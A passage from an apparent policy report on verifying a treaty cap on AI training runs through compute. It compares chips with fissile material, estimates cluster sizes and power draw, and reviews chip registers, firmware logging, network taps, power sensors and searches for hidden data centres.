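Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, so inspectors can largely ignore what a state's physicists know. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) points to past cases in which information about weapon design was not enough for a state to build a bomb. Fissile material is scarce, which makes it practical for the IAEA to keep account of it. It is also hard to produce, which gives inspectors time and narrows down where they have to look. A state that wants weapons-grade uranium needs an enrichment plant, and the plant's capacity largely determines how quickly the state could make enough for one weapon.

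Detection lets inspectors check records of fissile material without trusting the people who keep them. Baker notes that centrifuges making weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect some distance away.

A material with only one or two of these properties would help much less. A nuclear weapon also needs conventional explosives, for example, but every army has tonnes of them, so inspectors would learn nothing about a bomb programme by counting explosives.

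### Proposals to measure computing power before 2023

Researchers were suggesting that outsiders could measure compute several years before it became the standard answer to the objection that AI has no equivalent of fissile material. Sastry and colleagues mention that in 2020 Miles Brundage and others suggested a pilot project for measuring it. Thomas Reinhold's 2022 list of things that inspectors could measure included electrical power, cooling, network capacity and staff. A bank's data centre needs all of these too, so measuring them would reveal little about a site's purpose. But nobody can run a very large computation without power and cooling, so the measurements could put an upper limit on how much computing the site does.

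Scharre and Lamberth wrote in October 2022 that states could restrict large-scale compute. States could also restrict specialised AI chips, provided that they could control the spread of the chips and that the forbidden capability needed them. Many of the weapons that Scharre and Lamberth were writing about, such as small drones, do not need such chips, so this second option would not cover them.

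Scharre and Lamberth also doubted that training runs would keep growing. They thought it unclear whether the research justified AI laboratories' heavy spending on compute, and how long the trend could last. If the growth had stopped, many more organisations could have caught up with the leaders, and inspectors would have had far more places to watch.

Companies have so far kept concentrating more chips in single sites. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre had the computing power of about 80,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in August 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. The computing power of the largest site has doubled about every seven months. These sites also serve customers, so their size is only a rough guide to the size of training runs, but Scharre and Lamberth's doubt about the trend looks wrong for the four years since they wrote. Their other worry, that better methods would make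 training cheaper, has proved more accurate.

### The case for chips in 2023 and 2024

Baker's 2023 study compared nuclear and AI verification point by point. It covered only training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips. Baker thought inspectors might verify such training through mechanisms built into the chips.

Baker found many similarities between nuclear and AI verification. Both involve equipment with lawful uses, and both would require inspectors to deal with companies as well as governments. Inspectors could also keep accounts of a physical item, uranium for nuclear weapons and high-end chips for AI.

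Baker also found differences, most of which make arms control harder for AI. AI has no obvious equivalent of the stray particles that reveal an enrichment plant. Inspectors might have to establish what a piece of software or hardware had been doing, and nuclear arms control offers no precedent for that. Governments also negotiated over nuclear weapons after seeing their effects, while some of the dangers of AI were still speculative when Baker wrote. The one clear advantage for AI was that far fewer companies can make advanced chips than can supply uranium and the equipment to process it.

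Baker was unsure whether inspecting chips would be affordable. Rough estimates in the study suggest that, if the rules covered only large-scale development in data centres, inspections would cost about the same as nuclear non-proliferation inspections, or less. The IAEA had a verification budget of about $150 million in 2022.

Baker's study argued that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators had managed. The preparation included inventing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and setting up an initial inspection system that states could strengthen later. Baker called these "tall orders". The study therefore supports doing the research much more strongly than it supports the claim that states could have verified a treaty in 2023.

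Sastry and colleagues made the most detailed case for compute the following year. They argued that governments can regulate compute more easily than the other things that go into AI because of four properties. Large installations are detectable. Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them. It is quantifiable, since people can count chips and look up how fast they are. And only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Their ratings compare compute with data, algorithms, skilled people and the finished model:

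| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgments, but the ranking is hard to dispute. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the encryption algorithm RSA, and an AI algorithm would probably be no easier to restrict.

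Of the four properties, excludability is less useful for a treaty because it mainly helps a government deny chips to someone else. Sastry and colleagues make a related point that is more useful to inspectors, which is that a chip busy with one computation cannot do another at the same time. If inspectors could account for all of a chip's working hours, they would know that it had no time left for forbidden work. They could not do the same for algorithms and models, which people can copy freely.

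Detectability is the weakest of the four. Sastry and colleagues accept that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though they knew of no case involving an AI supercomputer. They also accept, like Daley, that finding a cluster does not reveal what its chips are doing.

### How big is a forbidden training run?

A hypothetical treaty that forbids training runs of 10^26 operations or more illustrates what inspectors would look for. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report runs above the same threshold to the government. The example assumes chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, roughly that of an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic. It also assumes that the run lasts 100 days and that the chips achieve 40 per cent of their peak, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data.

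- Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.
- Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), that comes to about 3.5 × 10^21 operations per chip.
- Dividing 10^26 by this gives about 29,000 chips.
- At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the cluster draws about 40 megawatts.

The power figure covers more than the chip. Sastry and colleagues give 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, excluding storage, cooling and the network between servers.

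A cluster of this size is a large industrial installation. The chips alone would cost roughly $900 million, at the price of about $31,000 each implied by Scher and colleagues' 2025 figures. A government could not put the cluster in an office building, and the local electricity supplier would know about it.

Still, 40 megawatts is small by 2026 standards. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the biggest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts, enough for about 26 clusters like the one in the example. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 follows at 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824. Epoch AI mostly tracks sites that will reach 100 megawatts or more, and says smaller ones are harder to find.

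Governments could presumably detect smaller facilities than a research group working from public information can, perhaps down to the 10 megawatts that Koopmanschap and Barten give as the limit for reliable detection by satellite. But a cheat who spread the run over a year instead of 100 days would need only about 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts. Newer chips use less power for the same work, which could bring the total below 10 megawatts.

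The level of the cap makes an even bigger difference. The number of chips and the power both rise in proportion to the size of the run, so for a run of 100 days:

| Operations | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 MW |

A satellite has a good chance of finding the site for a run of 10^26 operations but almost no chance of finding the site for a run of 10^24, which needs about as much power as a few hundred homes. Strict caps are therefore much harder to verify from outside than loose ones. This is presumably one reason Scher and colleagues wanted to combine their cap of 10^24 with monitoring of even fairly small clusters.

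Very large lawful sites create a different problem, because a state could declare one, use it lawfully for years, and then break the treaty within days. A data centre with the computing power of 760,000 H100s, working at the same 40 per cent utilisation, would finish 10^26 operations in less than four days. Satellites would not detect the change, because the building and its power supply would look the same throughout. A one-month detection goal, like the IAEA's for highly enriched uranium, would be far too slow. Inspectors would need some way to follow what the chips do from day to day, which they could not learn from the site's size alone.

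### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

Sastry and colleagues compare making an AI model to enriching uranium. Factories turn raw materials into chips, much as mines and mills turn ore into a concentrate called yellowcake. Developers then use the chips to train a model, as an enrichment plant makes uranium more potent. Both processes are slow and expensive, and outsiders could monitor either.

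However, they add in a footnote that the comparison is inexact, because chips do the processing and data is the material they process. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. This better comparison changes what inspectors would have to do.

A state needs roughly twice as much uranium for two bombs as for one, because the uranium in a weapon stays there. An inspector who knows how much uranium a state has can therefore estimate how many bombs it could make. Chips, however, can be reused after a training run. The 29,000 chips in the example could complete another run of the same size every 100 days until they wore out. Inspectors who counted them could learn how fast a state could train models, but not how many it had already trained.

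Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty with centrifuges, and they get around it by checking the uranium itself. A training run, however, produces a file, and no one has an instrument that can determine the size of the run from it.

Chips also give off nothing distinctive. They draw power and produce heat, but so does other industrial equipment. The nearest thing AI has to a signature is probably the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, which Epoch AI often uses to estimate a data centre's power. Estimates based on the number and type of chips are more reliable, and Epoch AI uses them when it can, but that information is harder to obtain.

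These estimates are good enough to find large sites and rank them, but nobody could rely on them to find a forbidden run inside a lawful data centre. Epoch AI says that the true figure is within a factor of 1.4 of its estimate about 80 per cent of the time. A site that it puts at 100 megawatts could easily have a capacity of 71 or 140, and the uncertainty in either direction is roughly as large as the entire cluster in the example. The estimates also concern how much power a site could use, which may differ from how much it is using.

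Epoch AI also has help that inspectors looking for a secret site would lack, because it finds candidate sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and databases before studying the satellite images. The owners of these sites are mostly happy to advertise them. The method's success with American companies is therefore fairly weak evidence of how well it would work against a government that wanted to hide a site.

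A further weakness is that a finished training run leaves no residue. Inspectors may still find uranium particles on the walls of an enrichment plant years after it has shut, but a chip that has spent 100 days on a forbidden run looks the same afterwards as one that spent them answering customers' questions. Inspectors who arrive late will probably learn nothing unless something recorded the activity at the time or someone talks. Baker suggests a tamper-evident log on each chip to provide the kind of evidence that uranium leaves by itself.

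Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips have many more lawful uses than enriched uranium. A state without nuclear-powered ships or research reactors has little reason to want highly enriched uranium, so its presence is suspicious, whereas thousands of AI chips in one building are normal. Many of those chips are running finished models rather than training new ones. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business that running finished models accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the AI workload, although Google put it at 60 per cent of the energy it used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021. These figures are old, but they show how much ordinary work could conceal a forbidden training run.

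A secret stock of chips is probably harder to find than a secret stock of uranium, but the owner has to do something conspicuous before the chips become dangerous, at least if the forbidden training run is large. A state can keep 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a small room without any power supply, and the material remains just as useful for a bomb. To train a large model, the owner of the chips has to install them in servers, connect them and supply megawatts of electricity for weeks.

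### Who can make the chips

Chips are most like uranium in how hard they are to produce. Sastry and colleagues report that the dual-use nuclear goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Some steps in making an advanced chip depend on a single company. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of the market for making other firms' most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depends on machines, made only by the Dutch company ASML, that print extremely fine patterns with ultraviolet light. Developing those machines took decades and billions of dollars.

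The United States has used such bottlenecks to cut off buyers. Scharre and Lamberth note that in 2020 it succeeded in depriving the Chinese company Huawei of advanced chips for 5G networks. The chips came from Taiwan, but the factories used American equipment, so the United States could set conditions. In October 2022 it placed restrictions on China that covered both AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and it updated them a year later.

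If nearly all advanced chips come from a few factories, treaty inspectors could start with the factories' output and follow the chips to their owners, much as the IAEA starts with declared nuclear material. This works best if every factory takes part. Scharre and Lamberth warned that export controls might encourage countries to build their own supply chains, and China is now doing so.

Analysts disagree about how far China has got in making its own AI chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimates that China's main chipmaker, SMIC, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of this capacity for Huawei's Ascend AI processors, it could make tens of millions of dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) each year. SemiAnalysis concludes that China is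 on track to meet a large domestic demand.

Epoch AI is much more pessimistic about Huawei's finished chips, because an AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which China has trouble making. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power out of each gigabyte in 2026, and nine times as much in 2028. Multiplying the two gaps suggests that Huawei's output is about half a per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and will be about 1 per cent in 2028.

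Smuggling would help, but not enough to close the gap. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, similarly finds that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output.

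The two sets of estimates conflict less than they first appear to, because SemiAnalysis counts dies and Epoch AI counts what Huawei can do with them once it has added memory. Epoch AI's comparison is probably more informative about the race between American and Chinese companies. But comparing Huawei with Nvidia is misleading for verification, because inspectors would want to know whether China can make enough chips to break a treaty, and it already can.

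Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's own chips, with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s and a power capacity of 170 megawatts. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it could complete the 10^26-operation run in about five weeks. That estimate may be too generous. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. But some evidently manage without them. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham examines this claim in detail in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

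Horinger's inefficiency makes a secret site somewhat easier for inspectors to find. The chips need about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing power, 50% more than in the worked example, so the same run would draw about 60 megawatts instead of 40.

American export policy also affects how many chips a treaty would have to cover in China. CFR, which opposed relaxing the controls on Nvidia's H200, estimated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so three million would be enough for roughly a hundred clusters like the one in the example. Lawful sales leave records, but smuggled chips drop out of those records, and customs officers cannot find them with radiation detectors, as they might find nuclear material.

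### Finding the chips that already exist

Even without smuggling, nobody outside the industry has a complete list of where the chips are. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. Epoch AI later estimated that 20.2 million H100 equivalents had been sold through 2025. Its database of data centres accounted for 5.2 million of these, about 26 per cent, at the end of March 2026. The other 15 million would be enough for about 500 clusters of 29,000.

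The problem is smaller than that number suggests, because Epoch AI concentrated on the largest sites and was not trying to find every chip. Chipmakers and cloud companies know where many of the others are, and a treaty could require them to disclose it. Trade records also help, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that uses customs and production data to estimate how many chips each country has. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using its compute, or getting around existing controls, without something like a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers. ChinaTalk could only hope that Washington had a credible secret estimate of China's compute.

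The IAEA faced a similar problem in North Korea, which had already been producing plutonium when it accepted full safeguards. During the first inspections, the agency found physical evidence that the country had processed more than it admitted. For chips, inspectors would instead depend on the records of factories, sellers and shippers, which a government that wanted to understate its stock could try to falsify.

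Chips become obsolete, however, while plutonium lasts for thousands of years. By January 2026 the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, accounted for less than a tenth of the company's AI revenue, and the newer B300 for most of it. If governments began recording every sale now, unrecorded chips would make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power, though a large stock of them could still carry out a forbidden run. The register would take several years to become useful, so governments would have to start it well before they agreed on a treaty.

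## How would a limit on training be checked through chips?

Suppose two rival states agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10^26 operations, which would take about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. Each state has to find out where the other's chips are, what computations they have run, and whether there are undeclared chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, set out an early and unusually complete scheme for doing this.

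Under Shavit's scheme, governments would keep a register of AI chips, starting at the factories. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and the developer would have to show that a declared training run had produced those weights. A state could break the limit unnoticed only by hiding chips, tampering with them or forging the history of a training run. Shavit assumes that a chip owner would cheat only if it could still appear compliant.

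### Finding and declaring the chips

Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide, as of 2023, that could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Monitors would record how many chips each plant produced and follow them through cutting and packaging to the buyer. Whoever last held a missing batch would be responsible for it. Each chip would carry a permanent identity number, which officials would enter in a register beside the owner's name. The register is still only a design, and states would have to trust the monitors at each other's factories.

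Inspectors would then need to check that the chips stay where their owners say they are. The simplest method Scher and Thiergart describe is to visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras that would show anyone removing them. Governments could start immediately if owners let the inspectors in.

Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server's message was sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can't make a reply arrive sooner, so a fast reply shows that the key is nearby. A slow reply shows very little, because the owner could have delayed it. Scher and Thiergart see the key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracted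 it could put it in another device and leave that device where the chip was supposed to be.

American worries about smuggling have brought location checks closer to use than most other parts of the scheme. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could fill about 15 of the 29,000-chip clusters. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that developers have already demonstrated the timing method on H100s. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from the Georgetown centre that published Mittelsteadt's study, recommends using the method and following up suspicious results with physical inspections. It describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received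 too little attention.

The US Congress has been considering a Chip Security Act that would require some check on the location of exported AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster says Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not comment.

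Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reported on 18 November that negotiators were considering adding the bill to the annual defence bill. Rehman points out that the version a House committee passed in March does not require timed signals. The Commerce Department could choose "periodic" audits instead, and an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand. An earlier draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) would have accepted a certificate from an American company that all the chips under its control were accounted for, which amounts to trusting the company.

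The bill covers exports, so it would give China no information about chips in the United States. It would help with a treaty mainly by giving governments practice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that governments could use export enforcement to test methods they might later need for an AI agreement.

### Recording what a chip has done

Even if inspectors know where a chip is, they also need to know what it has been used for. Developers divide a large model's weights among many chips, and each chip holds an up-to-date piece throughout training. Shavit would use these pieces as evidence. At random moments, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would pause the calculation, copy the piece to storage that the owner controls, and compute a hash of it. The firmware would keep the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or send it to a server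 that the inspectors trust.

The hash would keep the weights secret while stopping the owner from later handing over different ones. The recordings would have to be made at random times, because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each one.

The recordings can be rare. In Shavit's calculations, each chip makes one every ten days on average, so 29,000 chips working for 100 days would leave about 290,000 recordings. A site with 760,000 chips could finish the same run in four days, but this wouldn't help it cheat, because the chips would do the same total work and leave about as many recordings.

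All of this depends on firmware that a chip's owner would like to disable. Chips would have to reject any firmware that the manufacturer had not signed, and the manufacturer would have to sign only versions that keep the log. Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat these protections, so Shavit also wants inspectors to examine chips for signs of tampering.

Collusion between a manufacturer and its own government is harder to deal with, because the United States would rely partly on Huawei's firmware and China on Nvidia's. Shavit suggests publishing the designs of the security components so that each side can look for hidden weaknesses in the other's. Shavit's logging firmware is still a design, but Nvidia already sells chips with a feature called Confidential Computing, which can restrict a chip to code that both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart doubt that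 existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

AI chips also run climate models and other scientific calculations, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish this work from training. So some chips would have to be exempt at first, and inspectors could vouch only for the others.

### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Inspectors can detect a large training run by checking a small random sample of chips, because the run uses so many of them. Suppose a country owns 3 million AI chips and 30,000 of them, or 1 per cent, took part in a forbidden run. If an inspector picks 300 chips at random, the chance that none took part is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent, so the inspector finds at least one participating chip about 95 per cent of the time. The same sample size would work for a country with 30 million chips if 1 per cent of them had taken part.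 Two more independent samples of 300 would cut the chance of missing the run to roughly 1 in 8,500.

The calculation assumes that:

- The register is complete. If the run used unlisted chips, no sample from the register will find it.
- The inspector chooses at random, and the owner can't predict the choice or substitute other chips.
- Every chip that took part would reveal it. If only half would, a sample of 300 succeeds about 78 per cent of the time, and the inspector needs about 600 to get back to 95.
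- At least 1 per cent of the chips took part. The 29,000 chips in the example would be only 0.14 per cent of the 20.2 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide, so a global inspectorate would need a sample of about 2,100.

Shavit's formula has the same basic form. If a share *q* of the chips took part and a share *r* of those hold evidence of it, the inspector must check ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *qr*) chips to find that evidence with probability *p*. If each chip makes a recording every ten days on average, 95 per cent of the participating chips would have made at least one in a given month, which raises the required sample only from 299 chips to 314.

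Shavit used a version of this formula to estimate how many inspectors the world would need. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of 10^25 operations within a month of its end, they would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumes a world stock of chips equivalent to 30 million H100s, which is more than Epoch AI's figure for sales through 2025.

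The number of inspectors needed is inversely proportional to the cap. By the same method, a cap of 10^26 operations would need about 23 inspectors, and a cap of 10^24 would need about 2,300. These figures leave out the people who would analyse the records, and the figure of 1,000 chips a year is a guess. Shavit's method guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit, because a recording made before a run crosses the limit can't prove a violation. To be sure of catching a run of 10^26 operations, inspectors would have to look for runs above half that size.

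### Testing the developer's account

A hash from one chip doesn't show how large the training run was. For every recording that inspectors find, Shavit would require the developer to produce a "training transcript" with the settings, the data in the order it was used, and full copies of the weights saved during training. Inspectors would check that this history leads to the recorded weights, and could then add up the operations.

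Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would repeat only parts of it. They would load one saved copy of the weights, continue training on the listed data, and check whether the result was close to the next saved copy. For example, if the developer saved 1,000 copies during a run of 10^26 operations, repeating ten of the stretches between them would take about 10^24 operations, or 2,900 H100s for ten days. To protect the developer's secrets, inspectors would do this on a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides have vetted and cut off from outside networks.

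The match can never be exact, because tiny hardware differences make even two runs of the same training process diverge, and this leaves some room for forgery. Shavit discusses several ways to cheat, along with partial remedies. For instance, a developer might claim that the recorded weights were just the random numbers a model starts with, or might report one long run as many short ones. Both become harder if every run must start from numbers generated by a known formula.

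Developers could also be required to register a hash of their settings and data before training began, when they could not yet know which weights the chips would record. This is difficult with reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts and so generates much of its data during training. Shavit had no method that provably defeats forgery and left finding one as an open problem.

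*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a prototype that combines quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional repeats of parts of its training. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, it added very little work for the developer. The largest of these is about 500 times smaller than a model with a trillion weights. Liu and Sharma also wanted to help scientists trust each other's results, which is easier than catching a government willing to spend heavily on a forgery.

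Even a perfect transcript would show only that a declared run took place as described. To rule out a second, undeclared run, inspectors would have to account for the rest of the chips' working time, which Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". The example run needs 2.9 million chip-days. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year, so inspectors would have to account for 92 per cent of them to rule out a hidden run of that size, or 99 per cent at a site with 760,000 chips.

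This makes small errors important at the largest sites. An owner could claim that a permitted job took longer than it did and use the time left over. Baker and colleagues therefore include among their unsolved problems how to estimate the shortest time in which a given cluster could have done a given job.

### Six layers of verification

Shavit's scheme depends on the reliability of the chip's firmware and the register. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues proposed six largely independent layers of verification, so that a cheat who got past one would still face the others. They think each layer could verify compliance on its own if states built it fully. The assessments in the last two columns draw partly on later work.

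| Layer | What inspectors observe | What they must trust | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Code, data and weights on the chip | The chip's designer and factory | Basic versions on sale, probably not secure against a state |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or out of the building | The tap, which both sides must vet | Design |
| Analog sensors | Physical signals such as electric current | The sensor, which inspectors can own | Prototype on one chip, simulation for a whole site |
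| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | That some employees would speak up | Exist in other fields |
| Interviews | What employees say under questioning | Inspectors' ability to recognise lies | Exist in other fields |
| National intelligence | What spies and intercepted messages reveal | The agency that collected it, if other states are to believe it | Exists |

The effectiveness of the existing layers is the hardest to estimate. For example, nobody can calculate the chance that an engineer will report a secret training run the way Shavit calculates the chance of finding a chip.

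### Tapping the network

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a network tap, which copies passing data, on every cable that links a data centre to the outside world. Inspectors would receive only hashes of the traffic, and the owner would keep the traffic itself. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the owner to show, on a separate secure cluster, that declared work had produced the data. If the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

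Inspectors want to be sure that such a device captures everything, while the owner wants to be sure that it sends out nothing except hashes. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting passive splitters in the optical fibre, which divide the light so that the owner can read exactly what the inspectors receive but cannot change it. Neither side then has to trust a processor that the other controls. The researchers estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

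This method would make it hard for the owner to send the finished model out through the cables, but guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying it out on a drive. It would not directly reveal a secret training run.

Scher and Thiergart propose restricting the network as well as monitoring it. They suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. This would hinder training across groups much more than answering questions, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, while a chip that answers questions sends out only text. If a trillion-weight model needed one byte per weight for each exchange, a link carrying 100 megabits a second would take about 22 hours to transmit a single update, but it could carry tens of thousands of words of text a second.

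Inspectors can check this limit by examining cables and switches, without seeing any code, which is a great advantage. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably implement it with minor changes to existing technology. Its strength depends on how much data developers need to exchange during training, which research can change.

A more ambitious proposal is the "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or FlexHEG, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. It could compare the contents of the AI chip's memory with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described proposals for monitoring known chips as unfinished.

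### Measuring electricity

Sensors have made the most visible progress in 2026. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. From five seconds of recording, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models it had not encountered. Training stands out because the chip periodically stops to update the weights, which it does not do during inference, and this changes the pattern of the current.

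Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to disguise training as inference. Their original program missed some disguised runs, but an improved version caught at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. These results are encouraging, but the researchers devised both the disguises and the detector, and a government could spend far longer looking for a better disguise.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different approach on the same type of chip. The program learned the patterns of electric current the chip draws during permitted work, rather than during training, and raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

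It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 29,000 chips would produce about 79,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could probably ignore most of them, since a large training run should set off alarms on thousands of chips at once, but nobody has tested this on a real cluster.

A more serious weakness of Kimpson's method is that inspectors must first record the permitted work on the owner's chips. If the owner secretly runs some training during that recording, the program can learn to accept it. The program may then miss hidden training without raising extra alarms that would warn the inspectors. They can run a known piece of training to see whether the alarm goes off, but Kimpson found that this test does not expose every contaminated recording.

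Fitting a probe to every chip would be a large job. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, investigated whether one meter on a building's power supply would be enough. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In simulations, their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method detected at least 87 per cent of disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to get the same result by 93 to 267 per cent.

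Kimpson and colleagues think the meter's main advantage is that inspectors could own and guard it, and so would not have to trust the site's chips or staff. But the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

A sensor of this kind suits a site whose operator has promised to do no training. It is less useful where training is legal up to 10^26 operations, because it detects training but not whether today's run continues yesterday's. Inspectors there would still need transcripts, and could use the sensors to check the declared hours of training.

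### Asking the people involved

A forbidden run of this size would need engineers to build the cluster, keep it working and manage the training. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. The programmes would also have to protect whistleblowers from their own government. Interviews have similar strengths and weaknesses. One weakness is that a well-prepared team may all tell the same lie.

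The nearest current example again comes from export controls. The US Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give people incentives to report illegal chip exports, as Senator Mark Warner's office announced in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). An engineer who reports a secret state project to foreign inspectors would probably take a much greater risk than a smuggler's employee who contacts the American authorities.

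Intelligence agencies are the only layer of the six that doesn't need a treaty, because they can operate without the other state's consent. However, an agency may be unwilling to explain how it knows something, which makes its accusations hard to prove to others.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Sensors, taps and transcripts apply only to chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones, and conclude that finding hidden chips is most likely to fail as dangerous clusters get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100s can fit in a small building, but its cooling equipment usually looks out of place on a building that small. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

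Koopmanschap and Barten also looked at records of who owns the chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its figures to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for about 34 clusters of 29,000 chips, although nobody has shown that a single owner holds them.

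Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can't rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owner tries to hide the site. The 29,000-chip cluster is well within that range. They base their estimate on public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. A cheat would still risk being caught through satellites, records and informants, but on present evidence a state could not be confident of finding every such site.

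Scher and Thiergart would therefore put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for buildings. If the register listed every new chip, inspectors would need to search only for older ones.

### How long would it take to build?

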